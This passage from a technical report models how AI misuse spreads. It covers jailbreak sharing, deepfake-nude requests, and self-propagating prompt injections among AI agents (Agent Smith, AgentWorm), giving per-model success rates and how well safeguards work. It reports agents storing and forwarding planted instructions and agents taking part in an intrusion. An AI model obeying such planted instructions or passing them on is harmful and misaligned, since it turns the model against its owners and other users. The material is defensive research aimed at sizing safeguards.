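| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% |
| 17% | 6% | 83% |
| 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 56% | 2% | 2% |

Participation drops discontinuously as coverage rises, unlike in the SIR model. At 15% coverage, the safeguard keeps out only the people it covers. At 17%, participation stalls at about 6%, because too few people have thresholds low enough for it to spread further. Timing also matters far more than in the SIR model. Coverage of about 16% is enough to prevent the misuse from taking off, but reversing it once everyone has joined takes about 55%. A safeguard that would have worked at launch may therefore do little a year later, even though neither the tool nor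 the people have changed.

Such jumps may be less sharp in reality. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that in Granovetter's model, a little randomness in individual behavior makes cascades less sensitive to small changes in the group. If the person with a threshold of 2 sometimes joins after seeing only one rioter, the riot can spread even when no one has a threshold of 1. An analyst is therefore unlikely to stop a misuse by finding one person on whom the whole cascade depends.

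People are also influenced less by how many take part overall than by what they see around them. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy introduced the term complex contagion for behavior that needs reinforcement from several contacts to spread. They argued that such behavior spreads poorly through chance links between distant groups, since one link supplies only one example. A single member can carry a jailbreak from one forum to another, but the belief that it is normal to make fake nudes of classmates probably needs reinforcement from several friends. If so, closing one tight-knit group chat could do more to limit that belief than banning the same number of people scattered across a large platform.

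Hill and colleagues found no such effect for obesity. The risk rose in a straight line with the number of obese contacts, and the share of contacts who were obese made no significant difference. If the second or third obese contact had added more risk than the first, that would have been a sign of reinforcement.

### What forum data suggest about real misuse

Evidence from cybercrime forums suggests that AI misuse there spreads mainly from an outside source. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read 3,203 closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026, bringing the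 total to 175,290 threads.

Forum members had mostly adopted the same mainstream products as everyone else, for routine programming, marketing text and images. When Claude became popular for coding on the forums in January 2026, it was also becoming popular in the legitimate software industry. Members generally told people who asked for a custom AI bot to use a commercial one. Hughes and colleagues had expected a community to form around prompts for writing malware, as communities have formed around AI art, but they found hardly any sharing of such prompts. If contact between members had driven adoption, this sharing should have been common.

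Jailbreaks are an exception, because members did request them and pass them on. After late 2024, members complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. A short life limits a jailbreak's spread. Suppose each user passes a jailbreak to one other person every two weeks. Each user then recruits an average of 0.5 people if the provider blocks it after one week, and two if it survives for four weeks. The provider's fix also cuts off all users at once, unlike the steady removal rate in the SIR model.

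Forums still matter for learning. Newcomers valued the company of other members as much as the technical knowledge, and few wanted a chatbot as their teacher. Social contact may therefore draw people into cybercrime even if it has little influence on which AI tool they use. The CrimeBB data cover only forums that anyone can join. Invitation-only groups may behave differently, and someone with a profitable technique has good reason not to post it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a widely used technique would normally create a trade in tools and guides, and they saw little of one.

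A second study gives more detail on the timing. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web discussion site. The material dates from February 2018 to January 2026 and comes from 50,761 accounts. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

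Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterward. An outside source would produce this kind of abrupt rise after a public product launch. But 62% of all mentions were in the hacking community, and AI was first mentioned in the communities concerned with later stages of fraud only 18 months after the release for attacking banks and 27 months after it for money laundering.

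That delay might mean that knowledge spreads by contact from the technical communities to the others. The 8.8% of accounts active in three or more stages could carry it, and they wrote 48.4% of all the content. But they connect the communities only weakly. Only 259 accounts posted in both the banking and the laundering communities, while Sundriyal and colleagues would have expected about 890 if members had chosen communities at random.

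The evidence for the lag is only eight mentions, three in the banking community and five in the laundering one. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months after the release, the first would come as late as it did about one time in seven. Five mentions would be very unlikely to start as late as month 27 by chance, unless several came from the same conversation. Launderers may also have had less use for a chatbot than hackers did. Because the study counts mentions, it shows where people discussed AI but not who used it or who learned from whom. It provides fairly strong evidence for an outside source but only weak evidence for contact.

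Counts of total harm are even less useful for working out how a misuse spreads. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) compared reports from before and after ChatGPT's release, using about 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. Its method tests for a sudden change in level and a gradual change in trend, but a gradual rise could come from contagion, slow discovery through advertising, or existing criminals doing more.

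Contact is easier to see in the making of fake nudes. Cui and colleagues followed the Adult Requests board of 4chan, an anonymous image forum, from January 27 to March 8, 2026. Their software found 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people, and 16,876 requests. In a typical request, a user posts a photograph and asks others to undress the person in it. Three quarters of the requests concerned people who were not celebrities. At least 22.6% received a response, and the true rate is probably higher, because the software matched requests to responses by face and would miss unclear faces.

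Cui and colleagues found that a small group of 61 providers posted 4,981 items, or 20.7% of the total. Each used a consistent name and posted at least five items, and the most active posted 780. Requests peaked when that provider opened new threads. The five threads with the most requests all came from providers in this group, some of whom set rules about whom they would depict.

Whether this misuse spreads by contagion depends on whether requesters or providers count as cases. Most requesters never learn to make the images, so they can't pass the skill on, and their number depends on demand and on how visible the providers are. Some providers do pass it on, as 17 of the 61 gave others practical advice on equipment, prompts or training altered models. For teaching alone to keep up the number of providers, each provider must produce at least one successor on average before quitting (R ≥ 1).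 If only 17 in 61 teach, each teacher must produce about 3.6 successors on average. A single good tutorial on a public board could easily do that, but Cui and colleagues did not measure how many readers became providers, so R is unknown.

The concentration also means that the effect of a ban depends on who is banned. Banning one random requester prevents very little, while banning the most active provider would have removed 780 items in six weeks, at least until someone else took over. But banning all 61 providers would have directly removed only about a fifth of the material. Anonymous accounts posted the rest, and some of those may have belonged to the same people.

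None of these studies tested for social reinforcement. Cui and colleagues suggest that 4chan's anonymity and weak moderation make the practice seem normal, which is consistent with social reinforcement, but they did not measure whether seeing more requests made a person more likely to post one. On the cybercrime forums, social pressure was sometimes against using AI, and experienced members mocked people who posted malware they had written with it.

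### Questions for identifying the route

The answers to the following questions may differ for users and suppliers of the same tool.

- How did recent users first come across the misuse? If nearly all learned of it from another user, the contact threshold is a reasonable starting point. If many found it through search, advertising or a product they already had, expect a safeguard on sharing to reduce use without ending it.
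- Did use rise at the same time in groups that have little to do with each other? A simultaneous rise after a product launch suggests an outside source, while a slow movement from one group to the next suggests contact.
- How does a person's chance of starting change with the number of contacts already involved? A substantial chance with no such contacts indicates an outside source, and a steady increase with each contact indicates contagion. If the second or third contact adds more than the first, look for reinforcement and a possible jump.
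- Does each user need the skill, or do a few suppliers serve everyone else? With a few suppliers, count them separately and find out how new ones learn.
- For how long does a user encourage others, and what ends that period? The answer determines R in a contact process, and it may be much shorter than the period of use.

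## Calculating how much coverage is needed

When a misuse spreads by contact, an analyst first calculates the critical coverage for a perfect safeguard, 1 − 1/R0, then corrects it for safeguards that sometimes fail, for several safeguards acting together, and for people who have far more or fewer contacts than average. These corrections can change the answer more than the choice of R0 does.

### Safeguards that sometimes fail

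Suppose a safeguard covers a random share c of the population and stops a fraction E of transmissions to the people it covers. It then stops a fraction cE of all transmissions, so R = R0(1 − cE). R falls to 1 when

c = (1 − 1/R0)/E

| R0 | Efficacy 100% | Efficacy 80% | Efficacy 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 111% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 133% |

A figure above 100% means the safeguard would fail even if it covered everyone. With an R0 of 3 and an efficacy of 60%, universal use still lets 40% of transmissions through, which leaves R at 1.2. Universal use succeeds only if R0 is below 1/(1 − E), which is 2.5 for an efficacy of 60%, 5 for 80% and 20 for 95%. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* finds that a measles vaccine with 95% effectiveness can establish herd immunity only up to an R0 of 19, which is close to the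 limit of 20 and requires vaccinating nearly everyone. An R0 exactly at the limit, as in the table's 100% cell, is still too high, because the average chain of cases keeps getting longer as R approaches 1.

E must be the share of transmissions stopped, which may be far lower than the share of requests a filter blocks in a test. Suppose a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each harmful request, regardless of earlier attempts. Someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one request through. E is then 35% against people who try that many times, and even universal use of the filter can suppress the misuse only if R0 is below about 1.5.

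A safeguard can also limit the spread from people it fails to stop. *A COVID-19 vaccination model for Aotearoa New Zealand* assumes in its baseline that vaccination prevents 70% of infections and halves transmission from vaccinated people who become infected. If everyone had the vaccine, transmission would fall to 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of its original level, so the combined efficacy is 85%. An image service would have the same combined efficacy if it turned away 70% of would-be abusers and made its output harder to share, so that the remaining abusers recruited half as many people.

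The formula needs a further adjustment when safeguards arrive late. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) replaces R0 with R0(1 − f), where f is the share of people who have already been cases and cannot become cases again. If R0 is 3 and f is 25%, a perfect safeguard has to cover 56% of the remaining susceptible people instead of 67%. The correction does not apply if former users can easily take up the misuse again.

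### Complete and partial protection

A safeguard with 60% efficacy can work in two ways. It can completely protect 60% of the people it covers and leave the rest unprotected, which epidemiologists call all-or-nothing protection. Removing an app from a store may be close to this, because some people never look elsewhere and others immediately find a copy. A safeguard can also be leaky, like a filter that fails at random, which means it cuts everyone's risk from each contact by 60%.

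Britton and Lindenstrand (2008), in *Epidemic modelling*, give the same critical coverage for both kinds of protection. This is because hardly anyone meets more than one case while cases are rare, and the first contact has a 40% chance of causing infection under either kind. *An Infinite-Dimensional SIS Model* (2020) proves that the two kinds also give the same reproduction number in populations whose members differ in their contacts and susceptibility.

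Below the critical coverage, leaky protection leaves more people infected than all-or-nothing protection does, much as rotating protection among people does. After three contacts, all-or-nothing protection has still saved 60% of the people it covers, but leaky protection has saved only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 in which half the population received a vaccine with 60% efficacy. All-or-nothing protection left 50% of the population infected, and leaky protection left 63%. According to the final-size equations, 29% of vaccinated people are eventually infected with all-or-nothing protection and 47% with leaky protection. Unvaccinated people also do worse with leaky protection, at 79% against 71%.

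The gap was widest when efficacy was around 50%, R0 was high and the vaccine slowed the epidemic without stopping it. Both assumptions gave the same total in a scenario of rapid control based on Israel's vaccination campaign. The kind of protection can also change who should receive a scarce safeguard. Lee and colleagues found that when protection is leaky, it can be better to protect a less susceptible group, because the most susceptible people will be exposed often enough to get infected anyway. A leaky AI filter may similarly prevent more misuse by casual users, who give up after one refusal, than by enthusiasts, who keep trying.

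### Several safeguards at once

If several safeguards cover people independently of one another, and also fail independently, each multiplies R by its own factor:

R = R0 × (1 − c₁E₁) × (1 − c₂E₂) × …

A safeguard with 50% coverage and 60% efficacy multiplies R by 0.7. If R0 is 3, three such layers reduce R to about 1.03, just above the suppression threshold of 1, and a fourth reduces it to 0.72. A single layer with 60% efficacy could not suppress the misuse, even at full coverage.

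The result depends heavily on who has which layers. The table compares independent coverage with two extremes. In one, the same half of the population has every layer. In the other, the layers overlap as little as possible, so with two layers, everyone has exactly one.

| Layers | R, least overlap | R, independent coverage | R, same half covered each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
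| 2 | 1.20 | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.54 |

If the same half has all the layers, R can never fall below 1.5, because the other half remains fully exposed. AI safeguards could realistically overlap in this way. Someone using a major hosted chatbot may face refusal training, filters and account monitoring all together, while someone running an altered open-weight model on a home computer faces none of these. Adding a fourth layer to the hosted chatbot would barely lower R, but adding a first layer where there are none could lower it considerably.

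Failures may also overlap. If one jailbreak gets past three filters because their developers trained them on similar examples, the second and third filters add little protection. In the extreme case, if every request that passes the first filter also passes the others, three filters with 50% coverage each leave R at 2.1, the same as one filter.

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a combination of modest measures. It used a model fitted to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 US election. In the model, a story spreads faster when accounts with many followers post about it, and its appeal fades with time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues changed the model to represent different measures and compared the total number of posts.

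A prompt that made every user 10% less likely to share misinformation cut the total by 26.4%. Banning verified accounts after involvement in three separate false stories cut it by 12.7%. The modest combination used both measures, extended the bans to accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and kept earlier bans in place. It also reduced the spread of 5% of stories by a tenth after two hours and removed a fifth of those stories after four hours. This combination cut the total by 53.3%. A stronger version, with a 20% reduction in sharing and faster responses, cut it by 63.0%.

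These results support combining weak measures, but they do not show a threshold. Every story in the model eventually fades even without intervention, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured total posts, not whether R fell below 1. They also had to assume how well the measures would work on a real platform. Users who responded by posting screenshots or moving to another site would reduce the benefit.

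### People with many contacts

An average number of contacts can badly underestimate R0. Someone with 200 contacts is 20 times as likely to encounter a misuse as someone with ten, and can then pass it on to roughly 20 times as many people. Their contribution to the spread therefore grows with the square of their contacts. On a network whose links are otherwise random,

R0 = T × (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)

where k is a person's number of contacts, angle brackets mean an average over the population, and T is the chance that a case passes the misuse to any given contact. The formula subtracts 1 because one of a case's contacts is the person who passed the misuse on to them.

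Suppose 99% of people have ten contacts, 1% have 200, and T is 5%. The average number of contacts is 11.9. Based on that average alone, each case would lead to about 0.6 new cases, and the misuse would die out by itself. But the average of the squares is 499, and the formula gives an R0 of about 2. Random protection would have to cover 51% of the population to suppress the misuse. If only people with 200 contacts (the hubs) were protected, it would have to cover 63% of them, or about 0.6% of the population.

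Larger hubs make random protection almost useless. If one person in 10,000 also has 20,000 contacts, R0 rises to about 146, and random coverage has to exceed 99%. In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that in an idealized network where hubs can be arbitrarily large, the average squared number of contacts has no limit and the epidemic threshold disappears. Any chance of transmission, however small, can then sustain spread, and random protection fails unless it covers practically everyone. Real networks are finite, so they have a threshold, but it may be too low to be useful in practice. Protecting the hubs restores a useful threshold because it removes the few people who make the average square so large.

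Bak-Coleman and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too much on targeting the largest accounts. Follower counts on Twitter span eight orders of magnitude, yet banning repeat spreaders by size had a pronounced effect only when the policy included accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, which meant removing a large number of accounts. Smaller accounts did enough of the sharing to keep many stories spreading.

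One-way contacts need separate treatment. A virus that emails itself to everyone in an address book follows one-way links. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) measured such a network at a large computer installation in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*. The people important to the spread appear in many address books and have long ones themselves. Someone who appears in 200 address books but keeps an empty one may catch the virus easily but cannot pass it on. The same applies to AI agents that read a shared channel. Wang and Saxena (2026) calculate in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that ten readers of such a channel are enough for one compromised agent to start an outbreak.

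### Groups, bridges and gaps

Often an analyst knows which groups use a tool but not how many contacts each person has. With two groups, R depends on four averages: how many new cases in group 1 (a) and in group 2 (b) come from one case in group 1, and how many in group 1 (d) and in group 2 (e) come from one case in group 2. The reproduction number for the whole population is

R = ½ × [a + e + √((a − e)² + 4bd)]

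Suppose each enthusiast recruits 1.5 other enthusiasts and 0.5 casual users, while each casual user recruits 0.2 enthusiasts and 0.3 other casual users. R is then 1.58. Halving the rate at which enthusiasts recruit other enthusiasts lowers R to 0.91, but halving the rate at which casual users recruit other casual users lowers it to 1.57. *Threshold analysis of multi-group SIR models with heterogeneous mixing* concludes more generally that when one group reinforces itself more strongly than the others, small changes within that group can decide whether anything spreads.

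Unprotected people can also sustain a misuse if their contacts are mainly with each other. If a safeguard is perfect and everyone has about the same number of contacts, R is R0 multiplied by the share of an unprotected person's contacts who are also unprotected. With random mixing, that share is 1 − c, as in the simple formula. Suppose R0 is 3 and a safeguard covers 80% of pupils in a district of ten equal-sized schools. If the unprotected pupils are spread evenly, R is 0.6 and the misuse fades. If they make up the whole of two schools whose pupils have contact only with one another, R is 3 in those schools, and about 94% of their pupils, or 19% of the district, eventually become cases. The misuse can therefore spread wherever the share of unprotected people's contacts who are also unprotected exceeds 1/R0, even if average coverage across the district would be high enough to stop it under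 random mixing.

Physicists study such gaps using percolation theory, which describes when separate clusters join into a connected path across a system. In *Effects of confinement and vaccination on an epidemic outburst*, Toledano, Mula and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 people wandering at random around fixed homes. Two people could infect each other only if the areas they wandered in overlapped. When each person's range was less than about 0.6 times the average distance between homes, an outbreak stayed within a local cluster. Above that critical range, the clusters joined and the outbreak could cross the whole map. Near the critical range, the number of cases varied greatly depending on where the outbreak began.

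Toledano and colleagues then gave 10% of the population immunity. Choosing people at random raised the critical range only to about 0.63, by their formula. Choosing the people with the most contacts worked no better, because they lived close together and the clusters stayed connected without them. Choosing people who connected different clusters raised the range to about 1.1. This is consistent with the result about hubs, because nobody in the simulation had an exceptionally large number of contacts. An analyst therefore needs to know what holds a network together before deciding whom to protect. If a jailbreak passes between private groups through a few people who belong to several of them, covering those people could contain it better than covering the most active members of each group.

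Bridges are hard to find, however. The simulation identified them by counting how many of the shortest paths between all pairs of people ran through each person, which requires a map of the whole network. A simpler method, which checked only whether a person's contacts knew each other, worked noticeably less well. No outside observer has a map of who talks to whom in private chats, and even a platform would see only its own part.

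### What happened with computer viruses

Computer security researchers faced the same question about partial protection. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses, which then spread mainly when people exchanged disks and programs. They found that imperfect defenses could prevent an epidemic as long as infected machines passed the virus on more slowly than users cleaned them. Their follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), compared models with incidents in a large population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in an incident, partly because many spread too slowly to cross the epidemic threshold. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* points out that the 1991 model assumed evenly distributed contacts, whereas contacts in real networks are uneven.

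Worms were a harder problem because they copy themselves across the internet without anyone's help. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how well filters would have contained it if only some networks had installed them. The filters detected the worm's code and began blocking it two hours after the outbreak started. To avoid relying on lucky runs, the researchers used the 95th percentile of infections after 24 hours across at least 100 simulations.

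| Where the filters are | Share of paths between vulnerable machines that they cover | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customer networks of 75% of operators | 75% | Over 25% |
| The 20 best-connected internet providers | 95% | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected internet providers | 98% | Under 5% |

Filters at forty large providers, about 0.3% of the roughly 11,600 networks in the routing data, achieved far more than filters at the edge of three quarters of all networks. The large providers carried traffic between the other networks, so they were both hubs and bridges.

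Even so, the required coverage was very high. Each infected machine tried ten addresses a second, which works out at about three new infections an hour while most vulnerable machines were still uninfected. If every infected machine had been cleaned after exactly a day, R0 would have been about 72, and suppressing the worm would have required blocking 98.6% of paths. In reality, most administrators took 16 days to fix the vulnerability. Moore and colleagues therefore left clean-up out of the model and argued that the speed of worms invalidated most of the thresholds in earlier work on viruses. With no clean-up, any unblocked path lets the worm keep spreading, so partial filtering can only slow it. Against a worm ten times as fast, filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted.

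The study also compared blocking the worm's code with blocking the addresses of infected machines. In a simulation where every machine took part, address blocking contained Code Red only if each address was listed within 20 minutes of infection. An infected machine took 20 minutes on average to infect another, so a longer delay put R above 1. Code blocking worked with a delay of up to two hours, because a single update stopped every copy. Address blocking resembles banning abusive accounts one by one, while code blocking resembles fixing the flaw behind a jailbreak. Fixing the flaw has a clear advantage unless attackers can keep changing the technique. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that constantly changed its code would entirely remove the advantage of code blocking.

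### A threshold that moves

When an easy app replaces a difficult technique, R0 rises, and so does the critical coverage. If R0 doubles from 2 to 4, the coverage that a perfect safeguard needs rises from 50% to 75%. With such a safeguard at 60% coverage, R would be 0.8 before the app appeared and 1.6 afterward.

Whenever R0 doubles, the share of people left unprotected has to halve. If safeguards are imperfect, the required coverage can soon exceed 100%, which is impossible. When R0 rises from 2 to 4, the required coverage rises from 63% to 94% at an efficacy of 80%, and from 83% to 125% at an efficacy of 60%. The New Zealand model shows the same pattern for COVID-19 variants. At baseline effectiveness, the required vaccination coverage was 74% of the population for an R0 of 3, 91% for 4.5 and 98% for 6. With a less effective vaccine, it was 95% for an R0 of 3 and unattainable for 4.5 and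 6.

Efficacy can fall at the same time. If R0 is 3 and efficacy drops from 90% to 70%, the required coverage rises from 74% to 95%. A developer who aims for exactly the critical coverage at launch should therefore expect to fall below it later.

### What to measure, and how errors carry through

The calculation requires R0, the efficacy per transmission, the coverage of each safeguard and the overlap between them. It also requires a rough idea of how contacts vary and whether unprotected people are clustered. R0 is usually the hardest of these to estimate, because a growth rate alone does not determine it.

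Britton and Lindenstrand demonstrated this with the 2003 SARS outbreak in China, where cases grew by about 5.3% a day. They considered plausible averages of 3 to 11 days for how long people took to become infectious, and the same range for how long they then stayed infectious. Across those ranges, the growth rate was consistent with an R0 from 1.29 to 2.51, so the critical coverage for a perfect vaccine would be from 22% to 60%.

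The same uncertainty would affect AI misuse. In the SIR model, R0 is 1 plus the product of the growth rate and the average length of a case. If the number of users doubles every two weeks and each user encourages others for a week, R0 is about 1.35 and the critical coverage is 26%. If each user encourages others for 60 days instead, the same growth rate gives an R0 of about 4 and a critical coverage of 75%. Asking users how long they kept recommending a tool could therefore be as useful as counting users more accurately.

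Errors in R0 matter most when R0 is low. For small errors, the percentage error in the critical coverage equals the percentage error in R0 divided by R0 − 1. A 10% error in R0 therefore changes the critical coverage by about 20% when R0 is 1.5, 5% when it is 3, and 1% when it is 10. An error in efficacy has the same percentage effect at any R0. If the true efficacy is 10% lower than the estimate, the critical coverage is 11% higher. For a misuse that spreads easily, better tests of the safeguard's efficacy will therefore improve the estimate more than further work on R0.

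Because errors in R0 and efficacy act together, a range is better than a single figure. If R0 is probably between 2 and 4 and efficacy is between 60% and 80%, the required coverage is between 63% and 125%. The midpoints give 95%, which looks demanding but achievable. However, the top of the range is above 100%, so even full coverage might not be enough, in which case the developer would need a more effective safeguard or another layer.

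## Attacks that spread from one AI agent to another

AI agents often read messages from other agents, which may contain harmful instructions. If the receiving agent follows such an instruction and sends it on, the attack spreads without further help from the attacker. Of the kinds of misuse considered here, this one most closely resembles a disease. The main difference from the SIR model is that a cleaned agent can usually be infected by the same instruction again. Epidemiologists describe such infections with SIS models, which have only a susceptible and an infected group.

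Large groups of agents have already misbehaved together outside experiments. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 participants used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents may have learned of the board from one another, found it independently, or found it through something their tasks had in common. The best evidence about contagion therefore comes from experiments.

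### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. In each round, half the agents picked an image from memory and asked a partner about it, and the partner stored a copy. The researchers gave one agent a manipulated image that made agents that stored it behave harmfully. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents were infected.

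Let x be the infected share, β the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

dx/dt = βx(1 − x)/2 − γx

β is divided by 2 because an agent asks the question in only half of its chats. An infection lasts 1/γ rounds on average, so R0 is β/(2γ). As in the earlier case of former users who can start again, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, which here is 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R0 is 4 and 75% of agents are infected in the long run.

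The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. Since β is a probability and cannot exceed 1, any defense that cleans at least half of the infected agents each round will end the infection, however contagious the image is. Gu and colleagues left how to build such a defense as an open question.

A larger population gives defenders hardly any extra time. With perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

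### Safeguards that spread too

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a defense for the same simulated environment, intended for a defender who controls only a few agents. When one of those agents detects the harmful image, it creates a harmless substitute that other agents are more likely to pick from memory and share. This cure spreads through the same conversations as the infection. They proved that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones.

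That condition does not depend on coverage, because the cure spreads to the remaining agents by itself. But coverage still affects how much harm occurs before the cure starts to spread. If one agent in 100 has the defense, the infection reaches about 100 agents on average before it gets to one that can respond.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, state a stricter pair of conditions. The cure must convert infected agents faster than the infection converts healthy agents and faster than it reconverts cured ones. They tested Cowpox on 128 agents over 64 rounds, and in many settings nearly every agent became infected at some point. A spreading cure can therefore eventually suppress an infection and still allow a final size close to 100%. It also makes the agents more alike, since cured agents keep choosing the same image.

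Their alternative is a local check that each agent runs on itself. The agent rehearses conversations in several personas, and if the rehearsals keep producing the same image and similar answers, it searches its memory for the source and deletes it. At most seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) were ever infected in these tests. In two of the settings, the check detected 92% and 96% of infected agents, well above the 50% per round that is always enough to stop the spread in the Agent Smith equation. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of healthy agents. Every agent has to run the check, which a defender who controls only a few agents cannot arrange.

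A written warning can both protect the agent that has it and cure others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and instructions that agents pass on in ordinary conversation. If p is the chance of infection in one meeting, an infected agent has to meet more than 1/p others for the idea to spread. When the idea was in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session, p was 55%, so two meetings were enough. When the idea was in another file, p was 17%, so six were necessary.

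Adding a paragraph that warned about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, even to messages the researchers had optimized to overcome the warning. The warned agent also often persuaded the infected one to delete the idea. Such a warning lowers R by leaving fewer agents susceptible and by shortening other agents' infections.

### How many agents one message reaches

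Spread depends on the size of a message's audience as well as on its chance of success. Wang and Saxena multiply the two in a branching model:

R = k × p

The fan-out k is the number of agents that read a message, and p is the chance that a reader follows the instruction and passes it on. The values of p come from published tests of how often current models follow planted instructions. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed them 10.7% of the time, so R passes 1 with ten readers. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them 29.6% of the time, so four readers are enough.

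Even when R is above 1, the attack may die out early by chance. With ten readers and a p of 10.7%, there is a 32% chance that none of them passes the first message on. Let q be the chance that the chain from one compromised agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each reader must either fail to pass the message on, which has probability 1 − p, or pass it on and start a chain that itself dies out, which has probability pq. If the k readers act independently,

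q = (1 − p + pq)^k

and the chance of an outbreak is 1 − q. Wang and Saxena report this chance for 10 and 20 readers, and the same equation gives the other rows.

| Readers per message | R | Chance that one compromised agent starts an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 14% |
| 12 | 1.28 | 44% |
| 15 | 1.61 | 68% |
| 20 | 2.14 | 85% |
| 30 | 3.21 | 96% |

The risk rises steeply but continuously past the threshold. Reducing the audience from 20 readers to 12 roughly halves the chance of an outbreak, even though R stays above 1. An attacker can offset this by trying repeatedly. With ten readers, ten attempts have about a 78% chance of starting at least one outbreak. With eight readers, no outbreak is possible, but each attempt still compromises about seven agents on average.

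Spread depends only on the product of k and p, so making a model ten times as resistant does not help if messages also reach ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k grows with the membership, so any p above zero eventually becomes high enough for an attack to spread.

Both numbers are uncertain. Wang and Saxena treat their values of p as upper reference points, because their tests did not require the agent to pass the instruction on. The fan-out is easy to underestimate, because Wu, Ying and colleagues define it as all the contacts an infected agent makes before it recovers or someone stops it. An agent that posts to ten new readers a day for a week therefore has a fan-out of 70.

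Some contact between agents is also unintended. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined software for testing agents and found that one tool's default setup let supposedly separate test runs exchange data. Turning off network access for the receiving run stopped the exchange.

### What AgentWorm measured

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents run continuously, use tools on their owner's computer and talk to people and other agents through messaging apps. The researchers ran the real software on a closed network and counted a trial as successful only if the target permanently stored the harmful instruction, carried it out after a restart and passed it on.

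With up to three attempts per target, the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. On the first attempt, the rates for those two models were 22% and 62%, so a test with a single message would have made both look considerably safer. None of the infected agents recovered by themselves. In 90 follow-up trials, the instruction was still there after five restarts, so people or software outside the agent must remove it.

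Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95% to 97% of agents are infected in the long run, depending on the model. If they clean half, 37% to 58% are infected.

Faster clean-up thus helps a great deal without ending the outbreak. If s is the success rate, each infected agent adds up to ks new ones per cycle, which multiplies the number of infected agents by 1 + ks. Clean-up then multiplies it by 1 − γ. The infection grows from a low level if the product of the two factors is above 1, which is the same as

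ks > γ/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is 0.053 when operators clean 5% of infections per cycle and 1 when they clean half. With five contacts, ks lies between 2 and 4.2, so the infection persists in both cases. To stop it by clean-up alone, operators would have to remove 67% to 81% of infections per cycle. When they clean half and the attack succeeds at the average rate, it dies out only if each agent contacts at most one other per cycle.

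### Which safeguards stopped the spread

Zhang and colleagues also tested three kinds of safeguard on four of the models, for which the attack's average success rate was 65%.

The mildest defense was a set of written safety instructions like those OpenClaw users share with each other. General advice to be careful lowered the success rate to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as information, never as orders, lowered it to 53%. The strictest version also told agents not to change their own settings at anyone else's request, which lowered it to 37%. Its efficacy was therefore about 43%, far below the near-immunity that Papadopoulos and colleagues achieved with one paragraph.

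The two studies used different attacks, models and wording, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. In the AgentWorm trials, the model often failed because it read the safety rule and the harmful instruction in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the more specific one. A warning that works against one attack may therefore do little against another.

Restricting the commands that an agent can run reduced the attack's success rate to zero, because agents could no longer carry out the harmful instruction. But they still stored it, and the share that passed it on fell only from 76% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". The safeguard's efficacy is 100% against harm but about 8% against transmission, which determines R.

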